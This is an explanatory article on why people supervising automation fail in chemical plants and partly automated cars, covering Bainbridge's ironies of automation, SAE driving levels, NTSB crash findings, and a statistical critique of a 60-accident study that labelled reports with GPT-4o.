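# Human–automation failures in process control and automated driving: over-reliance, passive monitoring, mode confusion and maintenance errors

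## What operators and drivers do when a machine is in control

Human–automation failures are accidents and near misses in which a person supervises an automatic system that does most of the work, and the supervision does not go as the designers assumed. Researchers in human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology that deals with how people work with machines, study these failures. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, power stations and chemical plants. Later research also covers cars that steer and brake for their drivers.

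A board operator in the control room of a refinery or chemical plant monitors and adjusts the process using screens and alarms. The driver of a partly automated car supervises it while it keeps itself in lane. The plant's automation usually follows fixed rules written by an engineer and uses no AI. The car relies on software that has learned to recognise lanes and vehicles from camera and radar data. The jobs left to the operator and the driver are more alike than the systems themselves, which have little in common.

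### The control loop and the layers above it

A process control system consists of the sensors, controllers, valves and displays that keep a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and levels where they should be. Its basic unit is the control loop. For example, liquid might enter a tank through a valve and leave through a pump. The board operator enters a target level, called the set point, such as 60 per cent full. A sensor measures the level, and the controller subtracts the measurement from the set point and moves the valve in proportion to the difference. If the level has dropped to 55 per cent, the error is 5 points, and a controller with a gain of 2 opens the valve by a further 10 points. As the level rises, the error shrinks and the controller closes the valve again without any action by the operator.

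The Process Safety Leadership Group's *PSLG final report* (2009), British guidance on fuel storage, calls this bottom layer the "basic process control system". Other layers sit on top of it. Suppose the inlet valve sticks open, so that the level climbs whatever the controller does. At 80 per cent an alarm sounds in the control room (many tanks have a second, "high-high" alarm further up). The board operator has to work out what is wrong and stop the inflow some other way. If that fails, a safety instrumented function acts automatically at the dangerous limit, say 95 per cent. It has a separate sensor, its own logic and its own shut-off valve or pump trip. An interlock is a common form.

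The safety function has to be separate because a single fault can disable the control loop, the alarm and the operator together. For example, the controller's level sensor might jam at the target level of 60 per cent while the tank is filling. The controller would detect no error and leave the valve alone. An alarm that uses the same sensor would stay silent, and the board operator's screen would show the tank at the correct level. If operators miss one alarm in 10 and the safety function fails on one demand in 100, both will fail on one demand in 1,000, but only if no shared fault can disable both.

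### Who watches the road

In a car, the person's role depends on the level of automation instead of being fixed within a stack of layers. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard whose terms US regulators use, divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events. A separate task, the "fallback", is what somebody has to do when the system fails or leaves the conditions its makers designed it for. Three of the six levels matter here.

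| Level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who must act when the system cannot go on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, usually after a request |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

A Level 3 car might drive itself through a motorway traffic jam, reach a crash scene it cannot handle, and prompt the driver to take over. Under SAE International's definition, it keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the prompt. A Level 4 car with a serious fault reaches safety on its own, for instance by switching on its hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder and parking. Anyone inside is a passenger, so a Level 4 car can operate without a driver within a defined area or set of conditions.

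In a Level 2 car, the driver has to catch some of the system's lapses without a warning, because the standard does not count a momentary lapse as a system failure if it comes from the inherent limits of the design. The driver's behaviour does not change the level. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 2 car still has the role of driver, and the car does not become Level 4.

Nearly every vehicle that consumers can buy is at Level 2 or below. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that every vehicle on sale in the country requires the driver's full attention at all times, and describes Level 3 technology as "not widely available".

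Studies of "autonomous vehicles" often include Level 2 cars. Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, compared process accidents with accidents involving Level 2 to Level 4 vehicles. Other datasets exclude Level 2. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 US crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a highly automated system had been driving within the 30 seconds before impact. Among cars and other light vehicles, the share of crashes with no safety driver aboard rose from 5 per cent in 2021 to 89 per cent in 2025. Those crashes cannot have involved a driver at the wheel failing to monitor the system. Findings about "autonomous vehicles" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which levels the study covered.

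### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of why supervising automation is hard, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can increase the problems with its human operator. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then check that the automation is working properly and take over when it is not, but taking over requires skills that people acquire and keep by running the process themselves.

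Manual skill is the first thing operators lose when a machine is in control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. The lost skill is a bigger problem because operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong with the process. It is then also hard to tell whether an odd reading reflects the original fault or the operator's own clumsy correction.

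Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result. Classroom teaching alone does not replace this experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

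Operators also need a current picture of the process, including what has just changed, what is about to change and what to try next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. When an alarm calls an operator to a plant that has been running automatically, the operator has to act without that picture or take time to build it.

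Asking the same person to monitor the system does not help much, because laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automatic control can also hide a fault. If the tank in the earlier example springs a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays at 60 per cent. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall.

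Bainbridge thought automation should shut a process down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where the process can safely wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down manually. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The hard cases lie between these extremes, where a person or machine must keep the process stable because it cannot be stopped, as with an aircraft in flight. For these she suggested regular hands-on control or simulator practice, though she conceded that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. The most successful automated systems rarely need an operator to intervene, so they may need the largest investment in training.

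Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and some observation of plants, and contains no experiment. Most later work has been similar. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and likewise found that people who rely on successful automation lose process knowledge through inactivity, then struggle to react when the technology fails. They were looking for lessons for office work, and doubted how far findings from plant and aircraft emergencies apply there. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the usual remedies, including training and procedures, can also worsen the problem they address. Bainbridge had already noted one example, in which plants train operators to follow instructions but then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions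 don't cover a situation.

The part of the argument about lost skill probably applies less to drivers than to process operators, at least for now, because most people with a Level 2 system still drive by hand for part of nearly every trip. The part about keeping a running picture of the situation probably applies better. Drivers need far less than a quarter of an hour to take in a motorway, but one who has looked away at Level 2 may have no time at all.

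### The two jobs compared

Plants train board operators for the job. UKOPA (2025), the British pipeline operators' association, lists clear roles and assured competence in them as the first thing a high-reliability organisation needs. Drivers hold a licence for ordinary driving and learn about the automation mostly from the owner's manual, if they read it, and the manual may not be enough. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US accident investigator NTSB, examines two fatal 2024 crashes of Ford cars. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had only ever detected as stationary. The manual contained a warning that the system was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this specific limit.

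Wen and colleagues hold that plant operators have more authority than users of automated vehicles, who must still react under uncertainty. This seems wrong for Level 2, because the SAE standard has a Level 2 system disengage immediately when the driver wants it to. Only at Level 4 and above may the car delay disengaging. The driver does lack a dependable further layer of protection. The nearest thing in the Ford was automatic emergency braking, which the driver could switch off while the hands-free mode remained available. A board operator can also overrule most of the automation, though stopping a plant is expensive and people hesitate. UKOPA describes high-reliability organisations as very likely to stop and investigate when something seems wrong, and as accepting many more false alarms than is common in the process industries, which suggests that ordinary plants are more reluctant to stop.

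A board operator may be responsible for hundreds of control loops, far too many to scan. The operator therefore relies on alarms to identify the right part of the plant, but alarms are much less useful when dozens arrive at once. A driver monitors only speed, lane position, the gap ahead, and nearby vehicles and people. However, engineers can list a plant's variables in advance and set a limit for each, which nobody can do for a road.

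Operators and drivers differ most in how much time they have before harm occurs. If the example tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and gains 300 an hour, the board operator has half an hour between the alarm at 80 per cent and the trip at 95. Some processes are much faster, and Bainbridge wanted automatic protection for those. The Ford in the San Antonio crash was travelling at 74.7 mph. Its driver monitoring system, a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road, issued a first warning after five continuous seconds of looking away. At that speed, the car travels about 167 metres in five seconds.

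HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists recording and logging among the functions of a control system, along with telling the operator the state of the plant. An operator who suspects a problem can therefore look back at how a level has moved over the last few hours, but it can be hard to find the reading that matters among all the others. A driver has the view through the windscreen, which is better than any screen, and a few icons that show the mode. Neither shows whether the car has recognised a stopped vehicle ahead. Ford told the NTSB that emergency braking depends on the level of certainty in the sensor data that an object is a hazard. The icons don't show the driver that level.

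### Four kinds of failure

Over-reliance means leaving more of a task to automation than its reliability or design justifies. Passive monitoring means watching a system without acting on it, while attention fades or turns elsewhere. Mode confusion occurs when a user believes the automation is in a different state from the one it is actually in. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes it as a mismatch between the operator's mental model and the actual machine. A maintenance error is a missed, late or faulty inspection, test or repair that leaves equipment or a safeguard defective. It often creates a latent fault, which is a defect that stays hidden until the failed part is needed. For example, a corroded high-level sensor can go unnoticed for months until the tank overfills.

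Over-reliance and passive monitoring are easily confused, and the literature often uses "complacency" for both. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats complacency as a form of over-trust. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) quotes a definition of it as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". Over-reliance concerns how much a person leaves to the machine, and passive monitoring concerns whether they stay attentive. Each can occur without the other. A driver who watches the road closely and sees a stopped car in good time can still over-rely on the system by waiting too long for it to brake. A board operator who thoroughly distrusts an instrument can still stop paying attention to it at four in the morning.

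Over-reliance and passive monitoring often occur together in real accidents, because people who trust a system feel free to look elsewhere. In the San Antonio case, the NTSB found that the driver both relied too much on the automation and failed to monitor it. The two problems need different countermeasures, because a camera aimed at the driver's eyes can detect a wandering gaze but not an attentive driver's expectation that the car will brake.

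## Sixty accidents compared: how the failure types are distributed

Wen and colleagues tried to count how often these failures occur in real accidents. They assigned one failure type to each of 30 accidents at chemical plants and similar sites and 30 accidents involving automated vehicles, then compared the two distributions. They know of no earlier systematic comparison. The resulting percentages support few conclusions.

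### How the study worked

The reports on process accidents came from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and publishes a detailed report on each. Wen and colleagues took the 30 most recent final reports, released between September 2017 and May 2025. None of the plants used AI. They cite the NTSB as their source for the vehicle accidents, over the same years. To be included, a report had to describe the sequence of events, the instruments, what people did and what caused the accident.

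The researchers collected 70 reports, 35 from each field. They used ten to develop Accident Insight Extractor, a set of instructions for OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and revised the instructions until the output matched their own reading of those ten. They then used the tool to fill in a 20-field form for each of the other 60 reports, covering details such as the trigger, the sensors, the time to detection, the part people played and the type of failure. The first author did all the extraction and clean-up, and the two co-authors checked the results informally.

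| Failure type | What the label covers | Process control | Automated driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | A mistake in procedure or operation | 8 (26.7%) | 6 (20.0%) |
| Over-reliance | Delay because someone trusted the automation | 6 (20.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| Passive monitoring | Fatigue or disengagement | 5 (16.7%) | 11 (36.7%) |
| Mode confusion | Misunderstanding the automation's state | 4 (13.3%) | 3 (10.0%) |
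| Maintenance or inspection | A late or missed inspection | 7 (23.3%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Total | | 30 | 30 |

Wen and colleagues publish the percentages for these types, and the counts follow from them, since each accident is worth 3.3 percentage points.

The first four rows, reported together as human-related failures, account for 76.7 per cent of the process accidents and 96.7 per cent of the driving accidents. These percentages are not a separate finding, since they are simply what remains after subtracting the maintenance errors, which were 7 of the 30 process accidents and 1 of the 30 driving accidents. A technician who skips an inspection has also made a human mistake, so a slightly wider definition would put both figures at 100 per cent. None of the five categories covers an accident whose main fault lay in a sensor, a program or the design of the plant.

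The events that triggered the accidents differ more clearly. Most process accidents began inside the plant, with worn equipment, instruments that had drifted out of calibration or an unwanted chemical reaction. In the driving accidents, the most common triggers were pedestrians and cyclists (10 cases) and the unpredictable behaviour of other vehicles (7 cases). In five more, the car's software missed or misclassified something, but the study still attributes them to a person's mistake or to maintenance because each accident must have one of the labels in the table.

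### Could the differences be chance?

Wen and colleagues report no significance test, but their table contains everything needed for one. If the two fields had the same mix of failures, the best estimate for each row would be the average of its two counts. Maintenance would have 4 and 4 instead of 7 and 1, and passive monitoring would have 8 and 8 instead of 5 and 11. A chi-squared test measures how far the actual counts lie from these expected ones, by squaring each gap and dividing it by the expected count:

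- human error: 2 × 1²/7 = 0.29
- over-reliance: 2 × 1.5²/7.5 = 0.60
- passive monitoring: 2 × 3²/8 = 2.25
- mode confusion: 2 × 0.5²/3.5 = 0.14
- maintenance or inspection: 2 × 3²/4 = 4.50

The total is about 7.8. A table with five rows and two columns has (5 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 4 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would produce a total at least this large about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.10), which is above the usual threshold of one in twenty. The test is only approximate here because four of the ten expected counts are below 5.

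Maintenance contributes more than half of the total, so it is the row most likely to show a significant difference on its own. Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. If the eight maintenance accidents had fallen at random between the two fields, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about 5 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.052). But testing five rows raises the chance of a fluke, and the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.26. The uncorrected p-values for the other rows are 0.14 for passive monitoring, 0.55 for over-reliance, 0.76 for human error and 1.0 for mode confusion, so none of the five differences is statistically significant after correction.

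The strongest evidence for a real difference comes from pooling over-reliance and passive monitoring, which much of the literature groups together as complacency. The counts are then 11 and 20, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04. But there are 15 ways to split five categories into two groups, and nobody chose this one before seeing the counts.

The rows also depend on one another because each column adds up to 30. The driving column has almost no maintenance cases, so the other failure types together make up a larger share of it. Without the maintenance cases, over-reliance accounts for 26 per cent of the process accidents and 31 per cent of the driving accidents, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.

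Thirty accidents from each field are too few to tell whether the two fields fail in the same way. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 11 in 30 runs from about 22 to 54 per cent, and the one around 5 in 30 from about 7 to 34 per cent. If passive monitoring really accounted for 17 per cent of process accidents and 37 per cent of driving accidents, a study would need more than 70 accidents from each field to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

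### One label for each accident

These calculations depend on the labels being correct, but accidents seldom have a single cause. In the Philadelphia crash of March 2024, the second of the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB found several factors behind the driver's failure to respond. She was impaired by alcohol and cannabis, she had disengaged from driving (probably through phone use and over-reliance on the automation), and the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. A coder limited to one label could justify choosing human error, over-reliance or passive monitoring.

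The rankings in the table depend on a few such choices. In the driving column, passive monitoring leads over-reliance by 11 accidents to 9, so relabelling two would reverse the order. In the process column, human error leads maintenance by 8 to 7, so relabelling one would reverse it. Moving one of the seven maintenance cases to another heading would raise the p-value for that row from 0.05 to 0.10.

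Researchers usually deal with this by having two people label the same cases separately and reporting how well they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agreed on 21 of the 30 driving accidents, or 70 per cent, and both used the labels in the proportions shown in the table. They would agree on about 28 per cent by chance, so kappa would be about 0.59, which researchers often call moderate. They would still disagree on nine accidents, more than the largest difference between the two columns in any row, which is six.

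Wen and colleagues give no agreement figure and say they did no formal double-blind coding. They argue that the tool's structured output kept ambiguity low. This argument is weak, because a language model can fill in a form neatly even when the cause of an accident is open to dispute. Someone checking an answer the tool has already given may also be inclined to accept it, which is one of the failures the study set out to count. They also say that measures of the tool's accuracy do not apply because the reports' narratives vary so much. They could still have labelled some reports by hand first and counted how often the tool's labels differed.

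Wen and colleagues' account of their sampling is also unclear. They say they took the most recent 30 CSB reports, but also that they sampled at random within strata, including failure type. Researchers stratify in this way to get a balanced spread of cases. If Wen and colleagues balanced the sample by failure type, the distribution of failure types partly reflects their own choices. Re-coding the accidents with the public extraction tool would help settle these doubts, but they have not published a list of the cases, and outsiders have to ask them for the data.

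### Where the driving accidents came from

More fundamentally, the study needed 35 NTSB reports on automated vehicles by May 2025 for its driving column, but the NTSB does not appear to have issued nearly that many.

The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, a web page listing crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use, has six entries. The agency had completed four of these investigations by May 2025: Williston, Florida (2016), Culver City and Mountain View, California (both 2018), and Delray Beach, Florida (2019). Its report on the two Ford crashes followed in March 2026. A companion page, *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, covers more highly automated vehicles. Its two completed cases are a 2017 collision involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas and the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car with a safety driver aboard struck a pedestrian walking a bicycle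 across the road. Two investigations of January 2026 events involving cars operated by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, are still open.

That makes six completed investigations, so at least 24 of the 30 driving accidents must have come from other sources. The triggers don't match either. Wen and colleagues attribute ten accidents to pedestrians and cyclists, but only one of the six NTSB cases, Tempe, involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian or cyclist.

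There are several possible explanations, but outsiders cannot tell which apply without the case list. Some of the 24 may be crashes of cars that had automation the driver had not switched on. The NTSB's overview page, *Automated Vehicles*, mentions "numerous" investigations of crashes of vehicles equipped with automation, a group that can include such cases. Others among the 24 may be ordinary road crashes or come from another agency's files.

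If automation was not in use in many of these crashes, labels such as over-reliance and mode confusion hardly apply to them, and the column does not describe how automated driving fails. The 36.7 per cent figure for passive monitoring in automated vehicles should therefore not be quoted as established, whatever the significance tests show.

The NTSB named over-reliance as an issue in all four Level 2 investigations on its list, and in Culver City and Mountain View it also named distraction. Four crashes that an agency chose to investigate cannot establish a general percentage either. But the share is much higher than the study's 30 per cent, and the study's limit of one label per accident may partly explain the difference.

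### An explosion with no automation to blame

Automation may have had little to do with the process accidents. Wen and colleagues print the tool's full output for one case they call representative, a 2019 explosion at a US chemical plant that killed four employees and destroyed the production building. An operator mixing a batch by hand added a potassium hydroxide solution to a tank containing a silicon hydride polymer, and the two reacted to give off hydrogen. The drums of incompatible chemicals looked alike. Workers saw the mixture foam and a fog form, and tried to ventilate the building and evacuate, but the hydrogen ignited before they had finished. The plant had no working gas detector, and the detectors it had tried earlier had failed.

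The tool's entry for how the danger was detected is "Manual recognition by operators; no automated detection". Elsewhere, the paper states that every process accident in its analysis involved rule-based detection. If the explosion is one of the 30, that statement is wrong. The tool also classed the accident as a "response failure" and a "perception failure", but neither label appears in the published table. Somebody must have converted such entries into the five final types, and the paper does not explain how.

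The operator had no automation, so the accident cannot illustrate over-reliance, passive monitoring or mode confusion. It can be labelled human error, but the same mistake could have happened in a plant with no automation of any kind. A hydrogen detector and an alarm might have given the workers more time, so the case supports adding automation, but it does not show how people supervise it. The paper gives no count of similar cases among the other process accidents.

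### What French officials counted

French officials separated accidents like this one from the rest. The Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* draws on ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, up to the end of 2012. This part of the analysis covers the computers, programs, data links and screens of automated plants, together with the people in the control room. A separate part covers sensors. The analysts searched the database by keyword and arrived at 325 accidents. In 50 of them (15 per cent) the problem was that automation was missing or incomplete. The other 275 involved a failure of the control system or of the people supervising it:

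| Direct cause | Accidents | Share of the 275 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A component or program failed or malfunctioned | 102 | 37% |
| A control-room operator made a monitoring error | 173 | 63% |

"Monitoring error" in this analysis is much broader than passive monitoring. It includes any mistake by a control-room operator in perceiving, interpreting, deciding or acting. About half of these mistakes were errors of perception, and in nearly 80 per cent of those the operator lacked the necessary information, because an instrument was out of service or nobody had arranged for the reading to appear on a screen. So roughly 70 of the 173 operators could not have seen what they needed, though a coder using the five-label scheme might well have labelled them inattentive.

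Errors of interpretation made up more than a quarter of the 173 errors, and wrong decisions and slips in carrying them out made up the rest. The French analysts list overconfidence in the automation as one type of wrong decision, but most of the wrong decisions came from operators who distrusted it. Over-reliance therefore looks much rarer here than in process accidents, where Wen and colleagues put it at 20 per cent. The difference may partly come from how the errors were coded. In 70 per cent of the monitoring errors the operator reacted late or not at all, and another coder might have attributed some of those cases to trust in the automation.

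The two sources are closer on maintenance. The Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy also identified 314 root causes in the 275 accidents. Of these, a quarter were poor inspection and maintenance, nearly a quarter were training and the organisation of work, and a fifth were programming. The maintenance share is close to the 23.3 per cent in the US process accidents, but the two figures measure different things, because the French analysts could assign several causes to one accident and most of their maintenance causes led to failed components. Still, maintenance probably plays a part in a sizeable minority of process accidents.

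### The Volpe review

Sheridan and Nadler, of the Volpe Center, the US Department of Transportation's research centre, wrote *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (2006) for NASA. They looked for causes in the organisation rather than in the behaviour of the person at the controls. The abstract mentions 37 accidents, but the text describes 38 events: 20 involving aircraft, 6 involving other vehicles, 5 in process control and 7 elsewhere. They chose these as lessons, mostly from books and earlier reports, and did not aim for a representative sample. A few have little to do with automation, and not all are accidents. The list includes the confusing "butterfly" ballot paper from the 2000 US presidential election and the remote control of a video recorder.

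The review has four categories of cause: design, procedure, management and training. An event can fall under several, and only nine of the 38 fall under just one. The assignments rest on one author's judgement. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant falls under all four. Two days before it, maintenance workers had left emergency water pipes blocked. During the accident a relief valve stuck open, and an indicator light showed that the valve had received the command to close but not whether it had closed. The operators, facing hundreds of badly organised alarms, cut back the emergency cooling water because they had been trained never to fill the system completely. If each accident could have only one label, a coder could defend choosing maintenance, mode confusion or human error for this one.

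Another of the process accidents fits none of the five labels. At a British chemical plant, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred, the computer should hold all its settings and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. As programmed, it held the water at the low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air through a relief valve. No component had broken and the software had worked as specified. Sheridan and Nadler attributed the accident to design alone.

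The three classifications therefore cannot be merged. Wen and colleagues ask what the person did wrong, the French analysts ask whether a component or an operator failed and then why, and Sheridan and Nadler ask what the organisation got wrong. An operator who misses an alarm because the screen is badly laid out could count as passive monitoring in the first scheme, a perception error in the second and a design failure in the third. Only the French analysis, which includes no car accidents, has enough cases for its main percentages to be fairly stable.

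### Why accident reports give no failure rates

Even with better labels and a larger sample, accident reports would not show how dangerous each kind of failure is, because they record only the times something went wrong. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times it could have gone wrong.

Wen and colleagues attribute 9 of 30 driving accidents to over-reliance, but accident files alone can't show whether over-reliance raises the risk of an accident. That also depends on how often drivers over-rely on the system in trips without accidents. If the 30 accidents came from 100,000 trips, and drivers over-relied in 30,000 of those trips, the accident rate would be 3 in 10,000 both with over-reliance (9 in 30,000) and without it (21 in 70,000), so over-reliance would make no difference to the risk. If drivers over-relied in only 3,000 trips, the rate would be 30 in 10,000 for those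 trips and about 2 in 10,000 for the rest, so over-reliance would be very dangerous.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the French figures, the average number of accidents a year involving the control system tripled between 1992–2001 and 2002–2012. The Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy suggests that centralised automatic control had become more widespread. If three times as many plants had installed it, the number of accidents per plant would not have changed. The analysts also warn that their database records events and does not measure reliability, and that it covers some industries more fully than others. For example, authorities watch plants with large stocks of dangerous substances more closely, so more of those plants' accidents may be recorded.

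Accident reports also leave out most of the times a person noticed a problem in time. A board operator who spots a faulty level reading and closes a valve usually leaves only a line in a log, and a driver who brakes for a stopped car that the automation missed leaves no record an investigator would see. This makes human supervision look worse than it is, which is one reason to be careful with the study's low success rates for human intervention.

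### Level 2 crashes that nobody reports

A researcher who wanted a larger sample of car crashes would probably use the reports that NHTSA has collected from manufacturers since July 2021. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a manufacturer to report any crash that happened within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being in use if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag opened, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was struck.

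The manufacturer has to hear about the crash first. The NTSB found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Ford's cars send it some driving data, but not whether an airbag has opened.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine manufacturers filed fewer than 10 each. Tesla listed data sent by the car as a source for 83 per cent of its reports. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the systems perform. But other manufacturers also sell many cars equipped for Level 2 driving. In a study of manufacturers that account for 80 per cent of the US passenger fleet, not including Tesla, more than half of the 2023 models had the equipment.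 The NTSB concluded that crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably underreported.

Manufacturers do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far people drive them, so the figures cannot show whose cars are safer. NHTSA also warns against treating the reports as statistically representative. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA described the scheme as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects and decided to keep it in its current form.

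That form is narrower than the original. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, manufacturers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if the only criterion it meets is that the car needed towing. The change took effect in June 2025, so a drop in reports after that date would not by itself mean fewer crashes.

Even when a crash is on file, the car may not have recorded enough data to classify it. The main module for Ford's hands-free system saved no data on the San Antonio crash, and in Philadelphia it kept only the last two seconds before impact. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established whether the hands-free mode was on. Without that information, nobody can judge whether a driver was confused about the mode. US rules still do not require cars to record whether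 such a mode is on. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require similar records in new Level 2 cars, along with a system that notifies the manufacturer of any reportable crash.

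## Over-reliance on automation

Over-reliance can build up without anyone making a careless decision. For example, a board operator may trust a level reading that has been right for months and compare it with other instruments less often. The operator then catches fewer of its errors, so the trust remains. Suppose an automatic system gives a wrong result once in every 50 uses. Someone who checks one result in ten will find an error only about once in 500 uses. If that person counts the unchecked results as correct, the system will seem to be right 99.8 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 98 per cent.

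A long run without failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that fails on 3 per cent of trips has about a one-in-20 chance of completing 100 trips without failing. A commuter makes 100 trips in ten weeks, and ten weeks without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 2 per cent. Fatal failures are far rarer, so drivers can learn almost nothing about them from their own experience.

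### Matching trust to capability

Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the field's vocabulary in 1997. They use "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. "Disuse" means neglecting automation that would help, and false alarms are a common cause. False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose a gas detector catches 99 per cent of leaks and wrongly sounds on 1 per cent of the checks when there is no leak. If one check in 1,000 coincides with a leak, 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, and workers will soon learn to ignore the detector. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate a function without regard for how people will then perform. The operator is left with whatever tasks were not automated, as Bainbridge had complained, and Parasuraman and Riley think this can encourage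 both misuse and disuse.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that another person or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust is only one of its causes. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt it but leave a task to it because they have too much else to do. Over-reliance therefore does not prove that a person trusted the machine too much.

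Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, but it can still be too coarse. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution when it barely changes despite large changes in the automation's capability, as when a driver feels almost as safe using the system on a snowy street as on a dry motorway. Trust lacks specificity when a person applies it to the whole system instead of to separate functions. A car may hold its lane almost perfectly and still be poor at braking for stopped vehicles, a limit that mattered in the 2024 Ford crashes. Hours of good lane-keeping may raise the driver's confidence in the braking too, although they give no information about it.

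Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that support trust: what the automation has done so far, how it works, and what its designers intended it for. Trust that depends on only one of these can be volatile. Most drivers know little about their car's automation beyond how it has performed so far.

### Missed failures under constant reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 what they called the first empirical evidence that automation-induced "complacency" affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the same experiment.

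Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic routine that monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge malfunctions, most of which the routine corrected. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

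For half the participants, the routine's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the remaining participants, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The constant and variable groups therefore both had an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block left to catch.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the next 11. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions that the routine had missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Lee and See cite a related 1993 paper in which, under constant reliability, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes detected 53.4 per cent of failures and those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. The high scorers had been expected to detect fewer. Lee and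 See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

The level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose routine caught 56 per cent of malfunctions supervised it about as badly as those whose routine caught 88 per cent. This does not fit the simple account that people neglect automation because its good performance has led them to trust it, since a system that misses 7 faults in 16 gives them little reason for trust. Parasuraman and colleagues had designed the experiment around the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly meet a device in the same form settle on a view of it and stop revising it. On that account, how well people supervise automation depends on whether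 its behaviour varies. But the experiment divided only 24 people among its conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of reliability.

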